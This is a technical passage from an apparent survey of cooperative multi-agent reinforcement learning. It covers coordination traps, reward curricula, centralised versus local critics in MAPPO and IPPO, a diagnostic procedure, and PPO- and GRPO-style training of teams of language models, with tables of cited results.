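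Fu and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are more in variety than in score. Learning is slower than with independent policies, particularly in large teams, and each agent has to receive the actions of all the agents before it within the same step. Fu and colleagues recommend separate or identity-conditioned policies to anyone who mainly wants the highest reward. The advantage in the Climb Game is different, because independent policies cannot reliably find the best plan there.

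*Negotiated Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes overgeneralisation that arises during a policy update from overgeneralisation that arises when the agents act. Its agents negotiate in a strict nested order to avoid both.

### Exploring together

Ordinary exploration contributes to the problem because each agent's random choices make its partner's best action look bad. An entropy bonus prolongs this effect by keeping policies random.

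Agents can instead coordinate their exploration. Suppose both receive the same random number from 1 to 3 at the start of each round and play A, B or C accordingly. They then see only the diagonal of the table, with rewards of 11, 7 and 5. A has the highest reward, so both policies move towards it. MAVEN, an extension of QMIX, uses a similar idea. It conditions the agents' values on a shared hidden variable and rewards the team when that variable has a recognisable effect on the team's behaviour.

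The example assumes that both agents already interpret the number the same way. If agent 1 reads 1 as A and agent 2 reads it as B, they get −30 whenever the number is 1, and they have to learn a common interpretation from the same shared reward as everything else. Zhao and colleagues note that methods that maximise such links between agents can still end at an inferior joint strategy. Other methods send agents towards rarely visited state-action combinations, which is difficult to scale to continuous or very large tasks. A shared random number is strictly a coordination mechanism, but a mild one, because two robots can generate the same sequence from a common seed without exchanging messages.

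### Changing the reward or the curriculum

Both agents playing A is a stable solution. If agent 2 plays A more than 65% of the time, agent 1's best response is also A, and ordinary PPO will keep them there. The only difficulty is reaching this solution, so a designer can train the team on an easier game first.

Reducing the −30 penalty to −10 lowers agent 1's threshold from 65% to 49%, and removing the penalty lowers it to 33%. Even removing it is not quite enough, because under random play agent 1 is then indifferent between A and C, and agent 2 prefers B. If the designer also raises the 11 to 20, A has the highest average payoff for both agents (6.7), and both move towards it from the start. Once they have settled on A, the designer can restore the original payoffs and they will stay there.

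*CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) turns this into a general method. It adjusts the target task's reward to create easier source tasks, trains agents on those, and transfers what they have learned to the target task. The paper reports that QMIX, HAPPO and HATRPO, which can all fail on tasks with strong relative overgeneralisation, overcame it when trained with this method.

The approach needs someone who already knows where the trap is and which joint behaviour to favour, and who can change the reward, which is usually possible in a simulator. When building a specific system, it is often the easiest option. It does not change the algorithm, and the agents remain independent after the curriculum ends.

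### Which of these games do messages solve?

Whether messages alone are enough depends on what they contain and when they arrive. The table compares two kinds of fixed message. In one, an agent sends its full observation. In the other, it sends the move it has just committed to, early enough for its partner to react. The entries follow from the rules of the games, not from experiments.

| Game | Every agent broadcasts its observation | One agent announces its move before the other acts |
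|---|---|---|
| Climb Game | No help, as there is nothing to observe | Removes the trap if the follower learns its replies in time |
| XOR game | No help, though separate networks solve it anyway | Solves it, even with shared weights |
| Recycling | Supplies the partner's battery level, but leaves the risk of going for a large item alone | Lets the partner follow to the large item |
| Stag hunt, Move Box | Little help if the agents can already locate each other | Lets the partner join the same stag or push the same way |

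If agent 1 announces its move before agent 2 acts, agent 2's policy can depend on agent 1's action, which makes the joint policy autoregressive. The naive extension can therefore include this remedy, but only if the system enforces an order within each step and the sender does what it announced. If messages arrive one step late, the announcement is useless in a one-shot game, but it may still help in Move Box, where pushing takes many steps. If both agents announce provisional plans at once, they face the same coordination problem in choosing plans. Learned messages cannot be relied on to solve this, because the agents first have to escape the equilibrium in which messages carry no information. Language models can easily announce plans, but *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents struggled to follow the plans they had told each other.

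Missing information is easily mistaken for a coordination failure. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) argue that independent policies have a limit that no critic can remove. In their main test, each of six agents receives a private number between 0 and 1. The two agents with the highest numbers must act and the others must not, for a reward of +1 or −1. Their method builds a graph with one node for every available action of every agent, passes information along its edges, and gives each agent a summary before it chooses. It succeeded in 95.7% of episodes, while seven other methods, including QMIX and independent Q-learning, scored between 23% and 45%.

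They compare these scores with a theoretical limit of 32.9% for independent agents, the chance that exactly two of six agents act if each acts with probability 1/3:

$$\binom{6}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^4 \approx 0.329.$$

This calculation assumes that all agents act with the same probability. If the task were only to have exactly two agents act, no matter which, separate policies could succeed every time by having two agents always act and the other four never act. Fixed roles fail in the experiment because the agents must compare their private numbers. But each node in the graph contains its agent's observation as well as an action, so an agent can learn the others' numbers from the summary. An agent with all six numbers can rank them and act correctly on its own, so the 95.7% may come entirely from shared information.

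The ablation does not settle this, because cutting the links between agents removes the information along with the action dependencies. The test also lacks the obvious comparison with independent learners that broadcast their numbers. Under the game's rules, those learners should be able to come close to 100%.

### Are such traps rare in practice?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed that IPPO fails to coordinate in the stag hunt, but in the same paper doubted that this matters much. IPPO did well on some of the hardest StarCraft maps, so the obstacle to independent learning in matrix games seems to be absent there. They suggest that a long task breaks a difficult simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones, and urge researchers to reconsider whether relative overgeneralisation is a practical problem.

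The explanation has some support. If one marine starts firing and a second joins a moment later, the attack still works, and the second can respond to what the first is doing. In effect, the agents act in turn. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language agents, which are a quite different kind of agent. Handovers, where one agent can start and the other finish within a time window, were easier than tasks that need strict synchronisation.

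But Move Box and the recycling task are also sequential, and agents got stuck in both, so having many steps is not enough to prevent this. It helps if a partial effort loses little reward and leaves time for a partner to join. StarCraft battles have both properties, and the benchmark also rewards agents throughout the fight, so a half-coordinated attack earns something. Although a high win rate there is good evidence about battles with dense rewards, it is poor evidence about tasks where a lone attempt loses a lot of reward.

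Agents also show signs of poor joint habits on ordinary benchmarks. *MEAL* (2025), which tests agents on a sequence of Overcooked kitchens, describes learned teams in which one agent cooks everything while the other stands idle, despite dense rewards and simple layouts. Once the first agent's solo routine earns a good reward, the second has little incentive to find a role. In football, Fu and colleagues' PPO agents scored in only 43% to 53% of attempts in the two-player pass-and-shoot drill, against 84% to 87% for two value-based methods with exploration bonuses. The researchers suspect that the distance-based reward led PPO to a poor local optimum. Yu and colleagues' PPO did far better on the same drill, so better settings or a different set-up can be enough to avoid the problem.

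The doubt is therefore reasonable for the benchmarks that prompted it, but whether it applies to a new task has to be checked. Someone building a team can usually estimate the penalty for a failed solo attempt and the reward for the safe alternative, and from these how often a partner must cooperate for cooperation to have the higher expected return. If agents that act at random cooperate much less often than that, an IPPO or MAPPO run that levels off early has probably found the safe option, and a more informed critic is unlikely to change that.

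## When to use a centralised critic and what to feed it

The reason to use a centralised critic is to get a more accurate learning signal, since the critic does not choose the team's joint plan. How much this helps depends on the task, and the clearest gains are on two tasks in the study by Yu and colleagues.

### Two tasks with a clear gain

In Hanabi, each player can see every hand except their own. The team scores up to 25 points by building stacks of cards in ascending order, and players spend tokens to give each other hints. Yu and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO on the game for up to 10 billion steps with at least three seeds. MAPPO's critic received the player's observation and the player's own cards, while IPPO's critic received only the observation.

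| Players | IPPO, average | MAPPO, average | IPPO, best seed | MAPPO, best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 | 24.19 | 24.23 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 | 23.87 | 24.01 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 | 23.06 | 23.71 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 | 22.54 | 23.16 |

The methods tie with two players, and MAPPO leads by 2.3 points with five. The larger game has more teammates who react to a player's hidden cards. The number of hidden cards cannot explain the lead, because a player holds five cards in a game of two or three and only four in a larger one. The training code credits each action with all the reward the team collects until that player's next turn. In a five-player game, this includes reward from the moves of four teammates who can all see the player's hand. A critic that receives the hand can predict those moves much better.

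The two methods' best seeds are much closer than their averages. With five players, the best IPPO run scored 22.54 and the best MAPPO run 23.16. IPPO can therefore learn to play five-player Hanabi fairly well, but less reliably than MAPPO.

The second task is the StarCraft map 27m_vs_30m, where 27 marines fight 30. MAPPO's median win rate was 93.8% and IPPO's was 69.5%, with standard deviations across seeds of 2.4 and 11.8 points. Each marine sees only what is within a fixed radius, but the outcome depends on the whole battle. A large team alone does not produce a gap. On 25m, where 25 marines fight 25, both methods won every game, so a better critic could not have raised the win rate.

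On both tasks, the return depends heavily on things that a single agent does not observe. Let $x_i$ be the local critic's input and $z_i$ the centralised critic's input, which contains $x_i$ and more. If both critics are accurate, the centralised critic explains more of the variance of the return, by

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}\big(V(z_i) \mid x_i\big)\big].$$

Suppose each of five agents observes one independent quantity that adds 1 to the variance of the team's return, and luck adds another 5. The local critic explains 1 of the total variance of 10 and the centralised critic explains 5, so $\Delta_i = 4$. With 27 such agents and the same amount of luck, the total variance is 32, of which the local critic explains 1 and the centralised critic explains 27. Hidden information that does not help to predict the return adds nothing to $\Delta_i$.

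### Needed, faster or more stable

A report that a centralised critic "helped" can mean several things, and they lead to different decisions.

A centralised critic is *needed* if well-tuned IPPO levels off at a lower score than MAPPO in nearly every run, however long it trains. Accurate centralised and decentralised critics give the same expected gradient, so the gap would have to come from noise or critic errors that more data does not fix. The nearest published case is the ribbon battle described earlier, where IPPO still performed poorly after a billion steps. Hanabi and 27m_vs_30m are weaker evidence because they show only that MAPPO scored higher within a fixed training budget.

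A centralised critic makes learning *faster* if MAPPO and independent PPO reach the same score but MAPPO gets there sooner. In a bachelor's thesis, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Centralized Critics in Collaborative Environments*, Mija (2022) compared PPO on the cooking game Overcooked with a version whose critic also received the partner's observations and actions. The two versions scored about the same with the partners they had trained with, but the centralised one converged about twice as fast. Neither was consistently better when paired with a model of human play. One passage describes the vector combining both agents' observations and actions as an input to the policy, although Mija says elsewhere that execution is decentralised. If the policy received this vector, part of the speed-up came from the agents having more information when they acted.

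Learning is *more stable* if typical runs score about the same but fewer runs fail. Part of the five-player Hanabi result is a difference in stability. Establishing such a difference takes many seeds, because one failed run in six can completely change the spread.

A centralised critic that only speeds up learning may not be worth the extra code if the simulator is fast, but it is worth a lot if every training run takes weeks.

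### Tasks where it made no difference or did harm

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, local critics and a centralised history critic usually did equally well, for example on predator-and-prey, small-box pushing and several StarCraft maps. The centralised critic did worse on Capture Target and cooperative navigation, as well as on Dec-Tiger and the Cleaner maze, described earlier.

On Capture Target, the centralised critic's disadvantage grew with the size of the grid. Going from a 6 × 6 grid to a 12 × 12 one multiplies the combinations of positions by 64 for two agents and one target, but by only 16 for an agent that considers just itself and the target. The centralised critic therefore has to learn about far more situations from the same amount of experience. Lyu and colleagues also point to the extra variance that teammates' observations add to the policy update.

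In cooperative navigation, agents drive to assigned places without colliding. These tasks have no poor equilibrium to get stuck in, the best action usually takes the agent straight towards its own goal, and agents have to coordinate for only a few steps. In 20 runs per method, agents with local critics converged reliably, while some runs with the centralised critic had trouble reaching the best solution. Teammates' observations rarely help to predict an agent's return here, so they mostly add noise. These experiments used plain actor-critic methods rather than PPO. The disadvantage of a centralised critic may be smaller with PPO, which relies more on sampled rewards.

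Other navigation results favour centralised training. In simulations by Pshenitsyn and colleagues, robots moving among random obstacles reached their goals about twice as often with MAPPO. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) also reports a substantial advantage for centralised training on cooperative navigation and attributes it to fundamental limits of decentralised learning. That explanation is too strong, because Yu and colleagues found that IPPO kept up with MAPPO on Spread, a standard cooperative navigation task in which three agents cover three landmarks. Classifying a task as navigation is therefore little help in deciding whether it needs a centralised critic.

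*Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) describes a further risk, the centralised-decentralised mismatch. If one agent behaves badly, a critic that evaluates the joint action also gives low values to its teammates' good actions, which impairs their learning. A local critic does not remove this problem in PPO, because the sampled reward still reflects the teammate's mistake. Fixing it requires separating the agents' contributions, for example by building the joint value from individual values.

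### Is IPPO with global information enough?

*Is MAPPO All You Need in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) compares the published code of several PPO variants and reruns them on five hard StarCraft maps. The policies take the same inputs in every variant, and only the critics differ. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Critic's input | 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5m_vs_6m | corridor | MMM2 | 27m_vs_30m |
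|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own observation (IPPO) | 84 | 88 | 98 | 87 | 75 |
| Global state only (MAPPO) | 53 | 26 | 3 | 93 | 95 |
| Global state and the agent's own features (MAPPO-FP) | 85 | 89 | 100 | 90 | 94 |
| Global state and a fixed random vector for each agent (Noisy-MAPPO) | 87 | 89 | 100 | 96 | 100 |

The analysis concludes that MAPPO does not outperform IPPO and that "IPPO with global information" is sufficient. The name is confusing because it refers to the last two rows, where the critic receives team-wide information and is therefore centralised by the usual definition. The analysis classes these methods as IPPO because each agent gets its own value estimate and computes its own advantages.

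In the table, a critic that gave every agent the same estimate, based on the state alone, did very badly on corridor and badly on two other maps. An informed critic that also distinguishes the agents did at least as well as the local critic on every map. With MAPPO-FP, the lead over IPPO was at most 3 points on four maps and 19 points on 27m_vs_30m, where Yu and colleagues had measured a gap of 24. The analysis doesn't report the spread across seeds, so differences of a few points mean little.

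Noisy-MAPPO is the most puzzling result, because the random vector contains no information about the battle. The agents share a reward, so the true value of a state is the same for all of them, and an accurate critic would ignore the vector. The improvement from 3% to 100% on corridor must therefore come from how the networks learn. The Noisy-MAPPO paper suggests, but does not test, three explanations: more varied policies, an effect like averaging several critics, and an implicit division of credit. Giving the agents different advantage estimates may also make their probability ratios less likely to all move together, which would keep the joint ratio smaller.

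### Four inputs for the critic

The table gives more detail on the critic inputs that Yu and colleagues compared on StarCraft maps.

| Input | What it contains | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Joined local observations | Every agent's observation in one long vector | Ineffective, especially on maps with many agents |
| Environment state | Every unit's health and distance from the map's centre, and the weapon cooldowns of the team's own units | Better than joined observations, but weak on the harder maps |
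| State plus own observation | Also the agent's identity, its available actions and its distances to other units | Strong on nearly all maps; 85.9% on 27m_vs_30m |
| The same, with duplicates pruned | Each feature only once | Equal or better on most maps; 93.8% on 27m_vs_30m |

Concatenating the agents' observations gives the critic a vector that grows with the team and leaves out anything no agent observes. These weaknesses may not matter much in small teams. The particle worlds supply no global state, so Yu and colleagues concatenated the observations there, and MAPPO did well with teams of two or three.

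The environment state is compact, but it omits agent-specific features. The bias of state-only critics, described earlier, is probably small on StarCraft, since the state critic did best on most of the maps where Lyu and colleagues tested the counterfactual method COMA with different critics. The missing features are therefore more likely than the bias to explain state-only MAPPO's poor results on hard maps.

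Pruning duplicate features seems to speed up learning on some hard maps. When training was limited to the smaller number of steps used by a competing method, the pruned input reached 75.0% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and the unpruned input reached 18.8%. The pruned input also did better on MMM2, by 51.6% to 28.1%, but the unpruned input did better on 10m_vs_11m, by 89.1% to 81.2%. Because someone has to work out which features overlap, it makes sense to start with the state plus the agent's own observation and prune if learning is slow.

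The critic also needs a suitable input for agents that have dropped out. In StarCraft, a dead unit's own observation becomes all zeros apart from its identity, but the global state continues to change. Yu and colleagues compared four ways of handling this:

1. Replace the critic's input with zeros and the agent's identity, which they call death masking.
2. Leave the global state in place.
3. Drop the steps after the agent's death and credit the later rewards to its last step.
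4. Replace the input with zeros alone.

Death masking clearly beat the second and third options, and it beat the fourth on a map where units have different roles. It also lowered the critic's error on most maps. Dead agents account for only about 20% of the steps on most maps, and their inputs look unlike the rest, so the critic predicts their values poorly. With a mask, it only has to learn one average value per dead agent. Death masking should also suit a robot whose battery runs out while its teammates carry on.

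### How messages shrink the gain

If every agent broadcasts all it observes, the choice of critic makes little difference unless the simulator supplies facts that no agent observes. Partial sharing reduces $\Delta_i$, because each message adds to $x_i$ and leaves less for the centralised critic to add. In the example with five agents, a local critic that also receives the quantities observed by two teammates explains 3 units of variance instead of 1, so $\Delta_i$ falls from 4 to 2. If all four teammates share their observations, $\Delta_i$ is 0.

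In Hanabi, the players' observations together include every hand. If the rules let players send their full observations, each player's own critic would have the information that Yu and colleagues added to MAPPO's critic. The policies would have it too, which would make the game much easier.

A centralised critic can still help when agents exchange messages. A short message can contain enough information to choose an action but not enough to predict the return. In the speaker-listener task, the listener can choose where to go from the target's colour, but the speaker's critic still has no information about how far the listener is from the target. If messages arrive late, a local critic also uses older information than a centralised one.

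When 27 agents broadcast everything they observe, each policy and each local critic receives all the agents' observations joined together, an input that worked badly for critics on large StarCraft maps. A centralised critic with a compact state may then do better than the local critics, although it receives no more information. This is a reason to keep messages short and put bulky information in the centralised critic's input, which is needed only during training.

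### Theory of critics with privileged information

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) studies why giving the critic extra information would speed up learning. It considers a single agent that acts on a summary $z$ of its history, such as its last few observations. Aliasing occurs when histories that imply different things about the state have the same summary.

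They compared a critic that receives only $z$ with one that receives both $z$ and the true state. Both bounds on the critic's error have terms for limited training, for limited capacity and for the mismatch between the situations the critic learns from and those it bootstraps from. The critic without the state has an additional term,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{km}\, \big\|\hat{b}_{km} - b_{km}\big\|_{\text{TV}} \,\Big|\, Z_0 = \cdot\,\Big]\Big\|,$$

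where $b$ gives the probabilities of the possible states given the full history, $\hat{b}$ gives them when only the summary is known, and $m$ is the number of steps before the critic bootstraps. The inner norm is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and the outer one averages over starting situations.

Suppose there are two possible targets and the listener has no memory. The speaker signals "red" once and then falls silent. Given the history, red is certain, but given the summary, the odds are 50:50, so the distance between the two beliefs is 0.5. If that gap persisted at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m = 1$, the term would be 10,000. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100. The bound therefore identifies a source of error but is too loose to give a useful estimate of its size.

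Privileged information also has a drawback in this theory. The update has to fit advantages that vary with a state the policy does not receive, which can leave a larger error than with a local critic. This resembles the extra variance that Lyu and colleagues found for critics that supply the learning signal. Lambrechts and colleagues assume linear function approximators and a fixed summary, and they compare upper bounds, so their result does not prove that one method learns faster than the other.

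The result suggests that a centralised critic should help a team most early in training, before the agents have learned what to keep in memory, and when the agents have no memory. If the teammates' policies stay fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem whose hidden state includes what the teammates remember. Giving the critic the global state and the agent's own history removes part of the aliasing, and adding the teammates' histories removes the rest.

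*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) proves that the policy gradient stays unbiased when the critic receives, along with the history, any signal that depends on the state, not only the full state. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) notes that the first explanations of why privileged critics learn faster assumed access to the full state, and that more recent work covers any additional information.

### When no global state is available

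The result for partial signals matters most outside simulators, where nobody can record the full state. During training, the critic can use images from an overhead camera, teammates' battery levels or their logged positions, as long as it also receives the agent's own history and the action being evaluated does not affect the signal.

You can test a signal before changing the training code by recording a few thousand episodes under the current policies and fitting two predictors of the return, one from the agent's own inputs and one from those inputs plus the signal. If the second predictor is no better on held-out episodes, adding the signal to the critic will probably not improve the baseline.

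For a team of two to four agents, the simplest critic input is all the agents' observations concatenated, with the agent's own first. For larger teams, a summary of the teammates' observations, such as their average or those of the nearest few, keeps the input from growing with the team. If the agents learn in the field without a shared training phase, local critics are the default. The main ways to reduce noise are then larger batches, better memory and, if the channel can carry them, messages.

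### A diagnostic procedure

Three experiments separate noisy learning signals from poor joint habits.

1. **Run IPPO with messages.** Use at least five seeds, preferably ten, with the settings discussed earlier, and include an identity number if the agents share weights. Train until the curves level off.
2. **Replace only the critic.** Keep the policies' inputs, the messages, the batch size and the number of passes unchanged. Give the critic the global state plus what the agent's own critic received before. If this needs a new learning rate, tune both versions equally.
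3. **Train a joint policy on a small version of the task.** One controller receives all the observations and picks all the actions. Three agents with five actions each have 125 joint actions, which is manageable, while eight agents have 390,625. The small version has to keep the feature that may cause trouble, such as an object that needs two robots. Run the first two designs on it as well.

Lyu and colleagues use the joint policy as an upper bound on what separate policies can achieve. The bound is the score of the best joint policy, which a training run may not find. If the trained joint policy scores below the separate policies, it has not trained properly and the comparison is uninformative.

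The score alone does not show whether the critic is working. A useful measure is its explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the actual return that followed each critic estimate $V$. A value of 1 means that the critic predicts the returns perfectly, up to a constant, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant guess. For accurate critics, the difference in explained variance between the centralised and the local one is $\Delta_i$ divided by the variance of the return.

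Many implementations compute the critic's explained variance against its training targets, which contain the critic's own estimates and so make the critic look more accurate than it is. Using returns from complete episodes avoids this. Explained variance is also meaningless when returns hardly vary. For example, a team that always takes the safe option in the Climb Game earns the same reward every time, so the explained variance is undefined.

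| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds differ widely; the centralised critic explains much more variance and narrows the spread | Noisy advantages | Keep the centralised critic, or collect larger batches |
| Both versions reach the same score, but IPPO takes longer | Slower learning, no lasting gap | Train IPPO for longer if experience is cheap |
| The centralised critic does worse than the local one and explains less variance on new episodes | Critic input too large, or agent-specific features missing | Add the agent's own observation, prune duplicates, mask inactive agents |
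| Nearly all seeds level off at the same low score with either critic; the joint policy does much better | A poor joint habit, or information missing from the messages | Broadcast all observations on the small version; if that changes nothing, change the reward, the curriculum or the order of moves |
| Scores rise and then collapse, and the probability ratios spread widely | Updates too large | Make fewer passes or use a tighter clip |
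| All three designs fail | Rewards too rare, exploration too weak, or a bug | Simplify the task until one design learns |

A clear difference in the second experiment does not rule out a poor joint habit, because a team can have both problems. The following example, with invented numbers, shows such a team.

Four warehouse robots collect light crates, which earn 2 points and need one robot, and heavy crates, which earn 9 points and need two. A failed attempt to lift a heavy crate alone loses 1 point. The robots broadcast their positions. IPPO with messages averages 41 points per episode over ten seeds, with seed averages from 22 to 55, and its critics have an explained variance of 0.20. With a centralised critic, the average rises to 52, the seed averages range from 49 to 55 and the explained variance is 0.75. The unexplained variance falls from 0.80 to 0.25, so IPPO would need roughly three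 times as much data to average out the noise equally well.

These results do not show that the team needed a centralised critic, because the best IPPO seed also reached 55 and no run with either critic scored higher. On a small version of the task with two robots, IPPO scores 24, MAPPO 26 and the joint policy 61. With separate policies and all observations broadcast, the robots score only 26, so missing information is not the problem. In recordings, the robots never touch the heavy crates.

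Trying to lift a heavy crate is worthwhile only if a partner joins with probability above $(2+1)/(9+1) = 0.30$, and early in training a partner joins about 5% of the time. The designer therefore starts half the episodes with two robots beside a heavy crate, removes the penalty and doubles the heavy crate's reward to 18. The threshold falls to $2/18 \approx 0.11$. A robot that is already beside the crate and picks one of its five actions at random joins 20% of the time, so lifting is worthwhile from the start. Once the robots lift reliably, the designer restores the original rewards. Partners now join far more than 30% of the time, so the robots keep lifting.

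After this change, IPPO averages 96 points (seeds range from 70 to 118) and MAPPO averages 112 (105 to 118). Training IPPO for three times as long raises its average to 111 and its worst seed to 103. The centralised critic made learning faster and more stable, but only the change to the training episodes and rewards was necessary.

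## Teams of language models trained with PPO-style methods

Researchers now train teams of language models with methods from the same family, and the result is often the naive extension under another name. A model's prompt is its observation. When the system pastes a teammate's output into that prompt, it adds a message to the observation. The model's action is its whole response $y$, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities,

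$$\pi_i(y \mid x_i) = \prod_{\mu} \pi_i(y^{\mu} \mid x_i, y^{<\mu}),$$

so the training code can compute a probability ratio for a response as it would for any other action.

In *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) model a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP with text observations and one joint reward. A common training method is MAGRPO (multi-agent group relative policy optimisation). As *MAS-OPD* (2026) describes it, every role starts from the same model and learns independently, and all roles receive the same team reward and advantage. Liu and colleagues group MAGRPO with the separate policy-gradient learners that Peshkin and colleagues analysed in 2000.

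Unlike the agents in Reference, language models already share a language, so they avoid most of the difficulty of learning a code from nothing. This does not guarantee that their messages are useful. In one test in *MAPoRL* (2025), three copies of a small model answered school mathematics problems, then revised their answers twice after receiving each other's. Majority-vote accuracy was 67.7% at first, 68.8% after one revision and 64.0% after two.

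Many of these systems also have no critic.

### The group average as a baseline

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a variant of PPO. It samples $K$ responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and compares each score with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}^{(c)} = \frac{R^{(c)} - \text{mean}(R^{(1)}, \dots, R^{(K)})}{\text{std}(R^{(1)}, \dots, R^{(K)})}.$$

The advantage then goes into PPO's clipped objective. Some versions don't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. The method is attractive because it saves compute by avoiding a critic, which for a language model is usually another language model. On a coding task, Liu and colleagues measured 4.5 GPU-hours of training for MAGRPO and 11 to 13 for methods with critics.

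Suppose one model writes a plan for a problem and a second model tries to solve it with the plan in its prompt. The team earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The solver succeeds 80% of the time after a good plan and 20% after a bad one. The team makes four attempts and earns an average reward of 0.5. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would double the GRPO column.

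| Attempt | Plan | Reward | GRPO's advantage for both models | Solver's advantage with an accurate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | Good | 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | Good | 0 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 4 | Bad | 0 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

GRPO uses the same group average as the baseline for all four attempts, whatever the plan was, so it penalises the solver equally for failing with a good plan in attempt 3 and with a bad one in attempt 4. If the planner writes a good plan half the time, the variance of the solver's signal is 0.25 with the average reward as the baseline and 0.16 with a critic that takes the plan into account.

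That critic does not need to be centralised. The plan is in the solver's prompt, so the solver's own critic would receive it too. The average is the right kind of baseline for the planner, because the planner determines the quality of the plan. The planner still gets −0.5 for its good plan in attempt 3, and a centralised critic that estimates $V$ would not prevent this, because the solver made its mistake after the planner had written the plan.

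If the models all respond once, simultaneously and to fixed prompts, the group average and a centralised critic both estimate the expected return from the team's joint history. The group average is a noisy estimate, with a standard error of 0.25 for four attempts and an even chance of success.

Tasks with several turns cause more trouble. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, point out that GRPO's comparison is fair only between responses to an identical prompt. After the first turn, each attempt has its own history of messages, so no two prompts match and every group has one member. A response compared with itself has an advantage of zero. One remedy is to sample $K$ new joint responses from every situation the team reaches, but the number of model calls then grows exponentially with the number of turns $H$:

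$$N = n\,\frac{K(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}.$$

For two models, four turns and $K = 4$, this takes 680 calls per task. A method with a critic can learn from a single attempt, which takes eight calls.

### Independent PPO in a debate

*MAPoRL* is the closest of these systems to the naive extension, and the paper calls its basic framework "multi-agent independent PPO". At each turn of a debate, every model receives the question and all the answers so far. Each model has its own critic, which receives the same text as the policy. As in the football drills, a centralised critic would add almost no information, because every prompt already contains all the earlier answers.

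The method goes beyond the naive extension in its rewards. A separate verifier model, trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, scores every answer at every turn. An answer's reward combines its own score with the whole team's average scores in later turns. In a three-turn debate without discounting, a first-turn answer gets a third of its reward from its own score and two thirds from the team's average scores in the next two turns. The rewards are therefore dense and partly individual. Adding bonuses for persuading teammates and for accepting correct majority opinions brought modest gains.

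Training used two copies of Phi-3, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, and testing used teams of three. The most informative test used a different kind of question from those in training. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and ANLI questions are about whether one statement follows from another.

| Trained on → tested on | Team | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI → GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
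| | Trained | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K → ANLI | Untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| | Trained | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

Accuracy in the first turn is the same because the researchers trained only the later turns. Without their teammates' answers, the trained models scored 60.4% and 61.1% on mathematics questions, against 60.9% for the untrained model. Training had therefore improved how the models used their teammates' answers, not their mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best tenth of 12,800 recorded debates lowered the teams' accuracy to 57.8% in the second turn and 52.5% in the third.

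These results are good evidence that independent PPO can teach models to use messages when each turn has its own score. They provide little evidence about learning from a sparse team reward, and none of the comparisons varies the critic's input.

### Turn-taking and rewards for each role

Zhao, Hu and colleagues trained teams with AT-GRPO, a version of GRPO named for its agent- and turn-wise grouping. In their coding task, one model writes a program and another writes tests for it, and they revise in turn for up to four rounds with each other's output in their prompts. At every step, the acting model produces four candidate responses to the same prompt. The algorithm compares them and carries only the best into the next step. This takes 32 calls per task instead of 680.

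Each model's reward is the team reward plus a local one. The team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward depends on whether a known correct program passes the tester's tests, so the tester cannot earn it by writing tests that reject every program.

The reported baseline is a single model of the same family, with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO. On planning tasks, the single model reached 14.0% to 47.0% and the team reached 96.0% to 99.5%. The team's average gains were 3.87 to 7.62 percentage points on coding and 9.0 to 17.93 on mathematics.

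These gains are hard to attribute to any one ingredient, because the models act in turn, which is itself a coordination mechanism, and the method also uses local rewards and a different sampling scheme. Even without training, the team's workflow did better than a single model. The grouping has one clear advantage over MAGRPO's. Only the acting model's response varies within a group, so the group average is a sampled version of COMA's counterfactual baseline, and a teammate's earlier luck cancels out. However, the published algorithm scores a candidate by the reward it earns at that step, so a response would get no credit for helping the partner later.

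### What changes when only the critic changes

In one published study, Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of a centralised critic in teams of language models. They trained pairs of models with either a critic for each model, which received only that model's history, or one critic that received both histories. Both setups used the same policies, data collection method and learning rates. The study also tested MAGRPO. The models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and the scores are averages over five runs.

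| Task | Turns | Test items | MAGRPO | Local critics | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a post (quality) | 1 | 100 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Expand an abstract (quality) | 1 | 100 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Write a program in two parts (pass rate) | 2 | 16 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Build letters in Minecraft (overlap with target) | 4 | 2 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Build a house under attack (overlap with target) | 4 | 2 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

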